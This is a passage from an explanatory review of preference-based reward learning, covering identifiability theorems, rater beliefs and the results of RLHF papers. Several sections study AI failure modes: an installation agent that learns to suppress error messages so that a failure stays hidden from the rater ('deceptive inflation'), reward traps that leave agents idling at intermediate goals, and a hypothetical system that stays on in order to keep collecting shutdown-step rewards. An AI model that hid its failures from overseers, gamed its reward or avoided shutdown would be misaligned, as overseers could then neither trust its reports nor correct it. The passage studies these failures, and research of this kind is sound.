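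So people look ahead, though neither account predicts their choices very closely. The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether regret or bootstrapped return is the better account. The participants had learned the rules of the game, so the experiment could not test what people's choices reveal when their beliefs are badly wrong. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) makes beliefs an explicit part of the preference model and includes a human study.

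How people choose also depends on what researchers teach them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught one group of ten people to calculate partial return in the delivery game and another group of ten to calculate regret. Each group's choices then followed its lesson more closely than an untrained group's did. When the participants then played a different game, about a spaceship, the training in partial return still influenced their choices but the training in regret did not, possibly because it was more tiring to apply.

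A lab could use such training to keep forecasts out of its ratings. This might work well for clips that show a whole delivery, but for chatbot replies it would remove most of what matters from the ratings.

### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy justify bootstrapped return with two axioms. The axioms connect preferences between partial trajectories, which researchers can ask people about, with preferences between lotteries over infinite trajectories, which are gambles on how everything turns out. A robot needs the preferences between lotteries, but researchers can't ask about them directly because nobody could read an infinite trajectory.

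**Axiom 1 (reward representation).** Some reward function r expresses the person's preferences between lotteries, in the sense that they prefer the lottery with the higher expected total reward. (Infinite totals may not be finite, so the formal version discounts later rewards and lets the discount shrink to nothing.)

**Axiom 2 (alignment).** The person imagines one way the future will unfold, consisting of a rule for how the agent will act and probabilities for how the world will respond. They prefer one partial trajectory to another exactly when they prefer the lottery that results from continuing the first in this way to the lottery that results from continuing the second. In the imagined future, the starting point must not affect the long-run share of time spent in each state.

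The Alignment Theorem has two parts. If both axioms hold, there is a pair of functions (r, V) such that the person always prefers the partial trajectory with the higher bootstrapped return. And for any such pair, r also expresses the person's preferences between lotteries. Both parts hold even if the future the person imagines is completely wrong.

The person's beliefs change the recovered reward only by a constant. Let m be the average reward per step that the person expects in the long run. The proof scores a partial trajectory by summing r − m over its steps and adding V, the expected sum of r − m from the final state onward. Subtracting m keeps that expected sum finite. The imagined future has the same long-run average wherever it starts, so m is a single number, and the person's beliefs otherwise affect only V.

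Suppose a robot earns 1 for each moment at its goal and 0 elsewhere. An optimist who expects it to reach the goal and stay there has m = 1, so the recovered rewards are 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. A pessimist who expects it to be at the goal half the time has m = 0.5, so the recovered rewards are 0.5 at the goal and −0.5 elsewhere. In both cases, the recovered reward is 1 higher at the goal than elsewhere.

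Adding a constant to every reward is harmless here because the trajectories never end, but in tasks that can end, it can reverse the objective. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a robot moves through a grid and each step has a reward of -1 until it reaches its goal. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth 1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever.

The theorem also requires r to be unique, apart from its zero and unit, because otherwise part of r could be moved into V. The proof compares partial trajectories that end in the same state, so what the person expects afterwards cancels and only the rewards are compared. To measure a middling reward, the proof repeats a step with that reward many times and compares the result with a mixture of the best and worst steps. If someone prefers 100 middling steps to 60 of the best and 40 of the worst, but would rather have 70 of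 the best and 30 of the worst, then the middling reward lies between 60% and 70% of the way from the worst reward to the best. Longer trajectories narrow the range. The proof uses shares of time for this purpose, where von Neumann and Morgenstern needed gambles with stated probabilities.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who both want a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One believes the walls are solid. The other believes the robot can pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, which would put the bottom left corner two steps from the goal instead of eight. Both compared random clips of length three. The learner recovered the same reward function from either person's choices, and needed about 15,000 comparisons to reach a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had made learning harder by leaving out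 pairs of clips that end in the same cell, and showing only such pairs sped it up. Multiplying the first person's value function by two, four or eight slowed it considerably.

The simulated people chose exactly as the bootstrapped return model prescribes. Real people may not, so Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when the learner assumes the wrong account. With unlimited data, and a learner that knows how the world works where it needs to, the recovered reward matches the person's preferences in these cases:

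| How the person chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| By cumulative advantage, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By cumulative advantage, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| By bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption because it includes partial return as the special case in which V is zero everywhere. But like the other assumptions, it fails if people with mistaken beliefs choose by advantage.

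The bottom left entry is the most relevant to current practice, because it covers people who look ahead and a learner that assumes they don't. Suppose one action has a reward of 0 and leads to a state the rater values at 1, while another has a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state valued at −1. The rater prefers the clip of the first action, because its total is 1 and the other's is −0.5. If that pair comes up often enough, the learner wrongly concludes that the first action has the higher reward. The recovered reward therefore depends on which pairs the researchers showed.

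### From clips to single replies

The theorem relies on partial trajectories that contain what the rater cares about, as Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge. In their setting, people see outcomes as well as actions and can tell to some extent whether their goals are being met, whereas a chatbot reply contains almost none of the outcomes.

Another gap is that the proof uses trajectories of every length and every sequence of states, including sequences that could never occur, like the impossible acts in Savage's theory. The simulation worked without them, but only because the simulated choices had exactly the right kind of noise. The imagined future also has to stay fixed while the rater reads. In the symptom example, reply B might persuade the rater that the symptom is often serious, which would also change what they expect to follow from reply A. Marklund and Van Roy mention a possible extension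 to raters who learn from what they see.

The most serious gap is that a comparison of two replies to one prompt is a comparison of single steps. The score of a reply is

r(prompt, reply) + V(situation after the reply)

and the verdicts depend only on this sum. A score of 3 may be 3 plus 0, for a joke that the rater enjoys and expects to have no further effect. It may equally be 0 plus 3, for a dull paragraph that the rater expects to get someone to a doctor. Any amount can move from one term to the other without changing a single verdict, however many replies raters compare.

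*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves a related result for rewards that depend on the state. Suppose people choose by bootstrapped return, every comparison is between two single transitions from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states together. With unlimited data, a learner that assumes people choose by partial return then recovers the value function plus a constant. The reward it assigns to a state is therefore the state's value, up to that constant, and includes the rewards the person expects to follow.

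Longer conversations often would not solve the problem, because a language model's state is usually the whole transcript so far. Two different conversations then never end in the same state, so the rater's expectations never cancel. For transcripts that begin with the same prompt, two explanations fit any set of scores perfectly, however long the conversations are. In one, each turn's reward is the amount by which it raised the score, and the rater expects no further reward. In the other, every turn so far has zero reward, and the whole score is the reward the rater expects later.

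Raters would have to see what happened to the user. In one story, a user might get a reassuring reply, miss an illness and go through a hard course of treatment. In another, a user might get a cautious reply and worry needlessly for three weeks. Both users are in the same good health a year later. A choice between these stories would reveal how the rater weighs the illness against the worry, because the stories are the same after that year. For ordinary replies, a learner needs outside information about what the rater expects, such as the probability the rater assigns to each consequence after each reply.

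### Advantage mistaken for reward

Knox and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about identifiability, partly because they define it less strictly. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited choices determine a reward function with the same set of optimal policies as the true one. The regret model meets this definition because clips that contain only optimal actions have zero regret and all others have more. Unlimited comparisons therefore reveal which clips, and so which actions, are optimal.

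If people judge clips by partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip, their choices can fail to identify the best policy in three situations. In the first, people choose without noise. Suppose a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. People will prefer a win to the safe result and the safe result to a loss whether the prize is 9 or 11, so their choices don't show whether the prize is more than 10, which it must be for the risk to be worth taking. In the second, trajectories can end at different times, so a constant in the reward that the comparisons leave undetermined changes the best policy. In the third, clips last a single step, as with chatbot replies, so the choices carry no information about how much to discount future rewards.

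Regret passes the test because Knox and colleagues assume that people recognize optimal behaviour, though they note that this will be less true where people have less expertise. When raters are mistaken, the data identify what the raters think is optimal. Even when raters are right, knowing the best action in every state is not enough to determine how much worse one consequence is than another, and measuring outcome-level values requires that information.

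In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) later asked what happens when people choose by regret but the learner assumes partial return, as most systems do. The learner recovers the advantage function and uses it as a reward. This does no harm if it recovers the function exactly. In every state, the best action has an advantage of zero and worse actions have negative advantages, so the highest possible total is zero, and reaching it requires taking a best action every time. In the treasure row, with a dead end on the left, each step right has an advantage of 0 and each step left an advantage of −2. A robot that maximizes the sum walks straight to the treasure. It also learns faster than it would from the true reward, because every step gives immediate feedback. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*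 (2026) cites this result as a reason learning with partial return can still produce the right policy.

Errors in the learned function can spoil this. Comparing clips of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to every step's score, so the learner could equally give steps right a score of 1.5 and steps left a score of −0.5. The robot can then gain 1 by stepping right and left again, and without discounting it will do so forever and never collect the treasure. If every loop loses points, the robot has the opposite bias and tries to finish, even in tasks where it would do better to carry on. In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues found 75 in which using the learned advantages as rewards did better or worse than choosing the action with the highest advantage. Loops correctly predicted the direction of the difference in 73 of them. Adding clips that continue after the task has ended,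 with zero reward, brought the learned scores closer to their correct values and reduced the problem.

Developers trained systems such as ChatGPT to maximize the score of each reply by itself, which amounts to ignoring everything that comes later in the conversation. Nobody has justified that choice if the scores are rewards, because rewards should add up over all the turns. Knox and colleagues think the choice makes sense if the scores are advantages instead. The code is the same under either reading, but an advantage already includes the future, so the best policy is to pick the highest-scoring reply at every turn.

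On this reading, a reward model measures how close a reply comes to the best available one, taking into account everything that follows. This is much closer to what users need than a score for pleasant text. But raters judge replies by the future they imagine, so the chatbot also learns their mistakes about what helps users.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply the idea to the steps of a language model's reasoning. They argue that people judge an unfinished argument by where they expect it to go and by what else the writer could have done. They tested their regret-based training method, RePO, on a benchmark where an AI judge compares answers. A small model's win rate, adjusted for length, was 37% with RePO. It was 24% with the standard method DPO, which trains a language model directly on comparisons,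 and 35% with KTO, which is based on a theory of how people weigh losses and gains. These results are evidence that RePO trains models well, but they are weak evidence about how people judge, because the researchers generated the comparisons for this test synthetically and labelled their mathematical ones by whether the answer was correct.

Kim and colleagues also prove that the best policy determines the reward only up to a term that depends on the state. The constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt is harmless when each reply stands alone, but it matters when training adds up scores over a conversation, because a chatbot's replies influence which prompts come next. Adding up the scores is safe if the constants make them advantages, but if they are values instead, the sum counts the same expected future outcomes again at every turn.

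### Means mistaken for ends

Marklund and colleagues begin with Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, in which case the assistant should cook them more often. Or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream. If it instead treats vegetables as her end rather than a means to health, it will keep serving her food she dislikes.

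Marklund and colleagues show that such a mistake can be disastrous, even though an agent that earns rewards for useful intermediate steps will at least take them. In their three-state example, the common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental goal −1, and the terminal goal a large reward M. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step. It then arrives at the instrumental goal, where it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, and from there it returns to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving, which earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step. The worst is to move to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

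If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best policy earns about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is a blend of 97% true reward and 3% value. The instrumental goal has a value of about 97 relative to the common state, because an agent that has reached it has finished the long wait and is one step from the prize. Blending in this value raises the goal's reward from −1 to about 1.9. An agent that stays there gets a learned reward of about 1.9 per step, compared with about 1.0 for an agent that keeps moving. Training therefore produces the agent that stays, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible.

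According to their general theorem, any fixed degree of blending has this effect once M is large enough and ε small enough. If the learner has recovered pure value, as it does from comparisons of single transitions, M only has to be slightly more than 1 when ε is small. Marklund and colleagues say the danger arises in environments where states with high reward are hard to revisit and an agent can spend unlimited time in states with high value but low reward.

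Advantage avoids the trap because it measures how an action changes the robot's prospects. In the treasure row, a robot rewarded with the value of its cell gets 9 for every step it spends next to the treasure, so it has a reason to wait there. A robot rewarded with exact advantages gets nothing for being close and loses points for every step it waits.

Something similar has happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to get a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent, trained on a learned reward function in a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, that went to the top rung and stayed there. The people giving feedback presumably liked seeing the agent reach the top because the key came next.

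Their other examples are hypothetical. One is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for about a minute at first, then for longer. If a reward function learned from therapists' judgments rewards each short success, the AI can collect that reward indefinitely by never moving on to longer periods, whereas a cured patient would stop coming. Another example is a system that people want to shut down. If it receives a small reward for each step towards shutdown, it does best by staying on and repeating those steps.

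Marklund and colleagues caution that real reward functions are unlikely to be exact blends of reward and value, and they leave a more general theorem to future work. The trap also requires an agent that can collect the same reward repeatedly, which a chatbot cannot do if its training episode ends after one reply. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, developers have not yet widely adopted training on comparisons of whole conversations. A developer who reuses a single-reply reward model to score every turn of a long conversation would create the conditions for the trap, because a chatbot could then earn more reward by keeping a user one step away from solving their problem than by solving it.

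## If we knew what raters believe, would their values be determined?

A reply's score combines how much the rater likes the reply with what the rater expects to follow from it. If a lab knew exactly what its raters expect, it could work out their values in some cases, but in others a range of values would still fit every comparison. A theorem from 2024 describes that range exactly.

### When raters see everything

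The theorem builds on a simpler result, which *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) credits to Joar Skalse and colleagues. In the simpler case, nothing is hidden from the rater, who compares complete trajectories, from the first state to the last, and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with each trajectory's return as its score. Given unlimited comparisons of every pair of possible trajectories, a learner can recover all the returns, except for an unknown constant added to all of them, much as it can recover the scores of replies to one prompt.

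The constant is harmless because it raises the expected return of every policy by the same amount. The comparisons therefore determine the best policy, even if they leave some rewards undetermined. For example, if state a always leads to state b, the learner can't tell how much of the reward belongs to each state, but the split doesn't affect any decision.

### The belief matrix

Lang and colleagues then hide part of the trajectory. The rater sees only an observation o, such as a log file that leaves out some of what a software agent did, and has a belief B(s | o) about how likely each trajectory s is. The rater scores the observation by its expected return:

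score of o = sum over trajectories s of B(s | o) × G(s)

Here G(s) is the return of trajectory s, and the difference between two scores goes into the Bradley-Terry formula as usual. The probabilities form a belief matrix, with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory. The beliefs can be arbitrarily wrong, as long as each row sums to one.

The paper's examples concern hidden things an AI system has already done, such as reading web pages before it answers, but the mathematics does not depend on when the hidden events happen. For a chatbot, the trajectory can run from the prompt through the reply and the user's action to the consequence. The observation is then the prompt and the reply, and the belief is a forecast of the rest. Bootstrapped return also includes a forecast, but it combines probabilities and values in a single number, whereas the belief matrix contains only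 probabilities.

Suppose the learner knows the matrix exactly and has unlimited comparisons. According to the theorem, a change to the returns leaves all the feedback the same if, apart from a constant, it meets two conditions:

- it averages to zero under every row of the matrix (mathematicians call the set of such changes the matrix's kernel);
- it is a possible return function, meaning that some assignment of rewards to states would produce it.

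The overlap between these two sets is the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the comparisons determine the returns up to a constant. Otherwise, no amount of data can do this, because the feedback depends on the returns only through their averages under the rater's beliefs.

Suppose the cautious reply about the symptom could lead to either an early diagnosis or three weeks of needless worry, and the rater thinks these are equally likely. The rater is sure that another reply will change nothing, which is worth 0. If the diagnosis is worth 4 and the worry −2, the cautious reply's lead is ½ × 4 + ½ × (−2) = 1. Values of 5 and −3 also give a lead of 1, and so do −2 and 4, which rank the consequences in the opposite order. Knowing the rater's belief rules out some pairs of values, such as 4 and −1, but adding any amount to one value and subtracting it from the other leaves the lead unchanged.

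A chatbot that learned −2 and 4 would still score both replies as the rater does. But if it could also influence which consequence came about, perhaps with a follow-up message, it would try to cause the worry.

Comparisons with further replies can remove this ambiguity. Suppose the rater thinks a third reply would lead to the diagnosis 80% of the time and to the worry 20% of the time. Its score is 2.8 if the values are 4 and −2, 3.4 if they are 5 and −3, and −0.8 if they are −2 and 4, so the comparisons identify one pair. To determine the values of ten consequences up to a constant, a learner needs at least ten replies for which the rater's forecasts differ enough.

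This works only if the rater cares about nothing except the consequences. If the rater also likes or dislikes each reply's text for its own sake, part of any score can again be attributed to the text instead of the consequences. A rater who values the diagnosis at −2 and the worry at 4 would also give the third reply a score of 2.8 if they valued its wording at 3.6. So even if the learner knows raters' beliefs perfectly, comparisons of single replies do not determine how raters value outcomes unless the learner also knows something about how they value text.

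### When hidden events can still be told apart

If each trajectory always produces one particular observation, and some trajectories produce the same one, the matrix has more columns than rows. Some nonzero changes to the returns must then average to zero under every row. The values may still be identifiable, because those changes may not be possible return functions.

In an example from Lang and colleagues, two hidden states look identical to the rater, whose belief about which one occurred depends on how long the hidden period lasted. Suppose the rater thinks the first state is three times as likely as the second if the period lasted one step, and that the two are equally likely if it lasted two. Any change to the states' rewards that leaves the expected reward the same at odds of three to one would alter it at even odds, so the comparisons determine both rewards.

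A noisy view can also be better than a clear but incomplete one. Suppose two results are worth −1 and 2, and the rater mistakes each for the other a third of the time and allows for this. A result that looks like the first then has an expected value of 0, and one that looks like the second has an expected value of 1. A learner that knows the error rate can use this difference of 1 to calculate the true difference of 3.

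### What standard training learns instead

Standard RLHF treats the rater's score for an observation as the return of the trajectory behind it, so training favours whatever looks best to the rater. Lang and colleagues compare this score with the true return. If the score is too high, the gap is an overestimation error, and if it is too low, the gap is an underestimation error. Averaged over everything a policy does, these errors satisfy

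apparent return − true return = average overestimation − average underestimation

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has more overestimation error and a higher apparent return than a policy with the highest true return. It shows *overjustification* if it has less underestimation error and a lower true return than that best policy. To show how informing the rater better can be a fault, Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest of the meeting on what to do next. If the student instead spends the whole hour on last week's work, the advisor is better informed but the hour is less useful.

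They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever standard training goes wrong, assuming that each trajectory always produces the same observation and that the data are unlimited. The proof compares a policy that training favours but that is not truly best with a truly best policy that training rejects. The favoured policy has the higher apparent return and the lower true return, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

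Either failure can occur without any intention to deceive, and even when the AI system did not create the false belief. In the symptom example, the benevolent but misinformed rater valued recovery at 5 and harm at 0. This rater overestimated the chance of recovery after the reassuring reply A (0.9 instead of 0.6) and underestimated it after reply B (0.7 instead of 0.8).

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
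| Apparent return | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| True return | 3 | 4 |
| Average overestimation | 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8 | 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7 |
| Average underestimation | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 |

Training on this rater's comparisons favours reply A, which meets both definitions. The name "overjustification" doesn't fit reply A well, because the reply contains no justification. A better example would be a chatbot that lists so many sources and precautions to satisfy the rater that the user gives up reading. When the hidden events come after the reply, both errors are partly due to luck, so even a perfect forecaster would have some of each.

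The two errors would cancel for a perfect forecaster, and the apparent return would equal the true one. Lang and colleagues prove this for an ideal rater who knows the AI system's policy and how the world works. When the system can hide its actions, the rater has to keep updating their beliefs as the policy changes during training. Rating chatbot replies requires less, because the rater only has to know what each reply leads to. Accurate forecasters could therefore train a chatbot to give the right replies even if nobody could recover their values from the ratings.

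### Four installation problems

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on an agent that installs software while a simulated rater reads only the log. In the first task, the agent installs a graphics driver, which earns a reward of 1. It can then stop, try to install a toolkit called CUDA, or try to install CUDA with error messages switched off. Successfully installing CUDA adds 10 to the reward. A failed attempt subtracts 5, or 6 if error messages were switched off.

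If the log mentions only the driver, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. Suppose the rater thinks these are equally likely. The rater then values the log at ½ × 1 + ½ × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure. If installations succeed half the time, installing with error messages off has an apparent return of ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5, though its true return is only 3. Installing with them on has an apparent and true return of 3.5. Standard training therefore produces an agent that hides errors, and would stop doing so only if the rater thought the chance of a hidden failure was more than five in six.

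A rater's suspicion can also lead the agent to behave badly. If installations succeed only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the driver. But a rater who sees a bare log and thinks there is a 90% chance of a hidden failure values that log at −4.4. Standard training then produces an agent that openly attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the rater prefers a visible error to a log that may be hiding one.

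In the second task, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then add a package called NumPy. A quiet installation leaves no message when it succeeds, while a verbose one leaves a long message that the rater dislikes. The best policy is to install NumPy quietly. But the agent can skip NumPy and still get the credit if the rater is trusting, and it does better with a verbose installation if the rater is distrustful.

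The researchers repeated the training with a learner that knew the rater's beliefs. These are the results, with the agent's best action in the last column:

| Task, chance of success and the rater's belief about a bare log | Standard training | Training that models beliefs | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50%; 50% chance of a hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Installs openly |
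| CUDA, 10%; 90% chance of a hidden failure | Installs openly | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy, 50%; 90% chance of a quiet success | Stops | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, 50%; 10% chance of a quiet success | Installs verbosely | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

Modelling beliefs helped in three of the four cases. It did not help in the first, because a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. As with the diagnosis and the worry, the comparisons determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, so the learner can assign too much value to the wrong kind. The second case has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its correct result to luck. The theorem guarantees that the learner finds the right returns only in the NumPy cases. The conditions were also very favourable, because the simulated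 rater followed the formula and the learner had the exact choice probabilities.

Modelling a rater's beliefs can even lead to worse choices than standard training. Suppose the rater can't tell actions a and b apart and thinks they are equally likely. Both are worth 0, while action c looks different and is worth 1. Standard training gets all three values right and picks c. A learner that models the beliefs could instead assign 5 to a and −5 to b, which fit the feedback just as well because they also average 0, and pick a. Such a learner needs a cautious way to choose among the values that fit, which Lang and colleagues leave to future work.

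Raters also can't always solve the problem by choosing differently. In another example, standard training misses the best action whichever result raters favour. The best action normally looks the same as a worse one, but occasionally produces a visibly different result. If raters favour the shared appearance, training picks the worse action because it always has that appearance. If they favour the different result, training picks an action that always produces it.

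### Small errors in the assumed beliefs

In practice, a lab would know its raters' beliefs only roughly. Lang and colleagues prove that this need not matter much if the ambiguity is zero. When the errors in the assumed belief matrix are small enough, the error in the recovered returns is at most proportional to them, and the same bound applies to the error in any policy's expected return.

How much small errors matter depends on how well the rater's beliefs separate the hidden events. The benevolent rater's believed chances of recovery are 0.9 and 0.7, so with an error of up to 0.01 in each, the inferred value of recovery, 5, could be anywhere from about 4.5 to 5.6. Now suppose the rater thinks the chances are 0.82 and 0.80, so that the same lead of 1 implies a value of 50. With the same errors, the true difference between the believed chances could be anything from 0 to 0.04, so the value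 of recovery could be as low as 25 and has no upper limit. We can therefore learn little about outcome-level values from pairs of replies that raters expect to have nearly the same effects, even if the raters strongly prefer one of them.

### Beliefs about features

Nobody reading a chatbot reply assigns a probability to every possible future. Lang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest modelling what people expect about the features they care about. Lang and Forré (2025) develop this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*.

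In one example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes gave positive feedback because they thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of the ball. A learner given these people's beliefs could attribute the feedback to grasping the ball rather than hovering near it.

In their theory, each trajectory has features of varying strength, and its return is the sum of each feature's strength times its value to the person. The person's feedback depends on the same values, but on the strengths they believe are present instead of the true ones. A human belief model lists the features, their true strengths, their believed strengths and any restrictions on the values. The ambiguity consists of changes to the values that would leave the feedback the same but change the return of some trajectory. It disappears if every trajectory's true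 strengths can be written as a weighted sum of believed strengths.

For example, suppose a child called Alice judges stories by four features: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. She rates four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear | Scary | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
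| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Only one set of values fits: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. This calculation needs numerical ratings. Comparisons would require a fifth story, because four stories give only three independent differences. Background knowledge can reduce the number of stories needed. For example, if a child's liking for scariness is known to be always equal and opposite to their liking for moral lessons, the learner doesn't need story 3.

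Raters who like text for its own sake are less of a problem if the text's appeal comes from a short list of features, such as length and politeness. When every reply has a separate appeal, each new reply adds an unknown. A short list of features keeps the number of unknowns fixed as replies are added, so the learner can eventually determine all the unknowns. This assumes that the list is complete and that a feature is worth the same wherever it occurs.

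Lang and Forré also give an example in which a rater misses a flaw. The rater judges code by whether it has a security vulnerability or a syntax error, how simple it is and whether it is valid. Only one piece of code contains a vulnerability, and the rater doesn't notice it. The feedback therefore reveals nothing about how the rater values vulnerabilities, and a learner could conclude that the rater likes them.

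Adding one piece of code in which the rater does spot the vulnerability solves the problem. The rater still misses the vulnerability in the other piece, but this doesn't matter as long as the learner knows that the rater missed it. Raters therefore don't have to be right about every item, but each thing they care about must affect their beliefs somewhere in the data. If no rater thinks about a drug interaction when reading medical advice, the learner cannot tell from their comparisons how bad they would consider it. Including replies where the danger is obvious would fix this.

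### Models that cover the true one

No lab has a list of its raters' features, so Lang and Forré require only a belief model that *covers* the rater's true model. One model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of returns and feedback that the other can. If the covering model also has no ambiguity, any values in it that fit the feedback give the correct returns.

These two requirements conflict. A more flexible model is more likely to cover the true one, but a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers. Lang and Forré demonstrate this with a robot hand that must press a button on a two-by-two grid. The rater sees the grid from one edge and can tell left from right but not up from down. The rater doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored or rotated. A model that allows a separate reward for each button position covers the rater's model but leaves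 an ambiguity, because a reward of 1 in one position and −1 in its mirror image cancel out in everything the rater sees. A model that requires mirrored and rotated scenes to have equal rewards also covers the rater's model, and it removes the ambiguity.

For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose taking the features from inside a large AI model. Sparse autoencoders break a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, and research with them suggests that simple linear formulas could translate such a model's features into human concepts. The same formulas would have to translate the model's representations of people's beliefs. Lang and Forré offer this as a preliminary proposal for others to test and do not report an experiment on it.

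### When the learner has to guess as well

So far, the learner has known what really happened and lacked only the rater's values. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that cannot see the true state either. For example, a chatbot sees a user's text and clicks but not the user's goals or interpretations. The beliefs in this paper are the learner's estimates of the hidden state, not the rater's. The learner calculates them from a model of the world that it also has to learn, so errors in that model distort its beliefs, the features it compares, and in turn the rewards it infers.

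They divide the resulting error in the reward into three parts. The first comes from having a limited number of comparisons and vanishes as that number grows. The second comes from the inexact model of the world, and more comparisons do not remove it. The third is a bias from a technical adjustment that keeps the estimate stable when the data contain too little variety.

Their guarantee requires the world to forget its past quickly enough that errors in the beliefs don't build up. Write κ for the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two states, where 1 means that the current state makes no difference and 0 means that some pair of states never leads to the same place. Write λ for the corresponding overlap between the observations that two states produce. The condition is

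α = (1 − κ)(4 − 3λ) < 1

If observations reveal a great deal, so that λ is close to 0, the theorem's condition requires κ to be more than about three quarters. When the condition holds, the belief error is at most 1 / (1 − α) times the error that the model adds at each step, or ten times that error if α is 0.9. Many hidden facts about users change too slowly to meet the condition. For example, someone who is seriously ill today will usually be ill tomorrow, and someone healthy will usually stay healthy, so κ is small. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner could still do well in such cases, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

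### When nobody supplies the beliefs

All of these methods need information about the rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, those beliefs can't be learned from the same choices that reveal the rater's values. They cite a 2018 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner. The planner is everything that turns what a person wants into what they do, including beliefs, habits and mistakes. Any behaviour then has several explanations. The person could be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they did. They could be perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst option, and want the reverse. Or they could want nothing and follow a rule that produces the behaviour. More observations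 cannot rule out any of these explanations, because each fits whatever the person does next.

If beliefs are free, almost any values fit a set of comparisons, so rival explanations are to be expected. Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. The argument adds that this preference gives no reason to choose a realistic explanation of a person's behaviour, one that contains their true values, and may count against it. Each of the three degenerate explanations takes little more than a description of the behaviour, plus a short instruction such as "the person wants to do this". A realistic explanation has to describe both the person's values and their particular mistakes, so it is likely to be longer.

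With a reward model, for example, the simplest account of raters' comparisons is that raters value each reply at exactly the score the model assigns it and expect nothing to follow from the reply. This account fits the comparisons as well as any that includes raters' forecasts, and it needs no belief matrix.

Researchers who infer beliefs from behaviour avoid the problem by assuming part of the answer. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman infer preferences together with false beliefs and a weakness for temptation. They assume that people otherwise plan sensibly, so the method depends on having listed the right kinds of mistake. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine assume that they know what people want in some tasks. If someone playing a game with a known goal keeps steering badly, the researchers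 can infer from the errors how that person thinks the controls work, then use those beliefs to interpret the person's behaviour when the goal is unknown.

A lab could try something similar with raters by setting the goal itself. It could ask which of two replies is more likely to get the user to a doctor, and use the answers to estimate the rater's forecasts. It would then combine these forecasts with the rater's ordinary comparisons. This works only if raters judge the replies by the given goal and not by their own preferences. They must also rely on the same forecasts when they make ordinary comparisons. If a rater can predict what users will do but normally picks the better-written reply without considering this, the lab would misjudge both the rater's beliefs and values.

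Lang and colleagues also suggest giving raters more information. A lab could combine many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones in which the rater sees everything, or it could let raters question the AI system about what it did. However, nobody yet knows how to make sure that the answers match the information the system has. Questioning the system would also help less with consequences, which the system can only forecast.

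## Do raters' beliefs about what happens next change their ratings?

People rate a self-driving car's later driving somewhat differently after watching it crash than after watching it drive well. This is fairly direct evidence that beliefs about the future affect ratings, but the effect is small and the ratings were of videos. The evidence on chatbot replies is more limited. Some researchers have asked raters which advice would help most in the long run. Others have measured which features of a reply people reward, but this reveals little about what people expect the reply to cause.

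### An early sign

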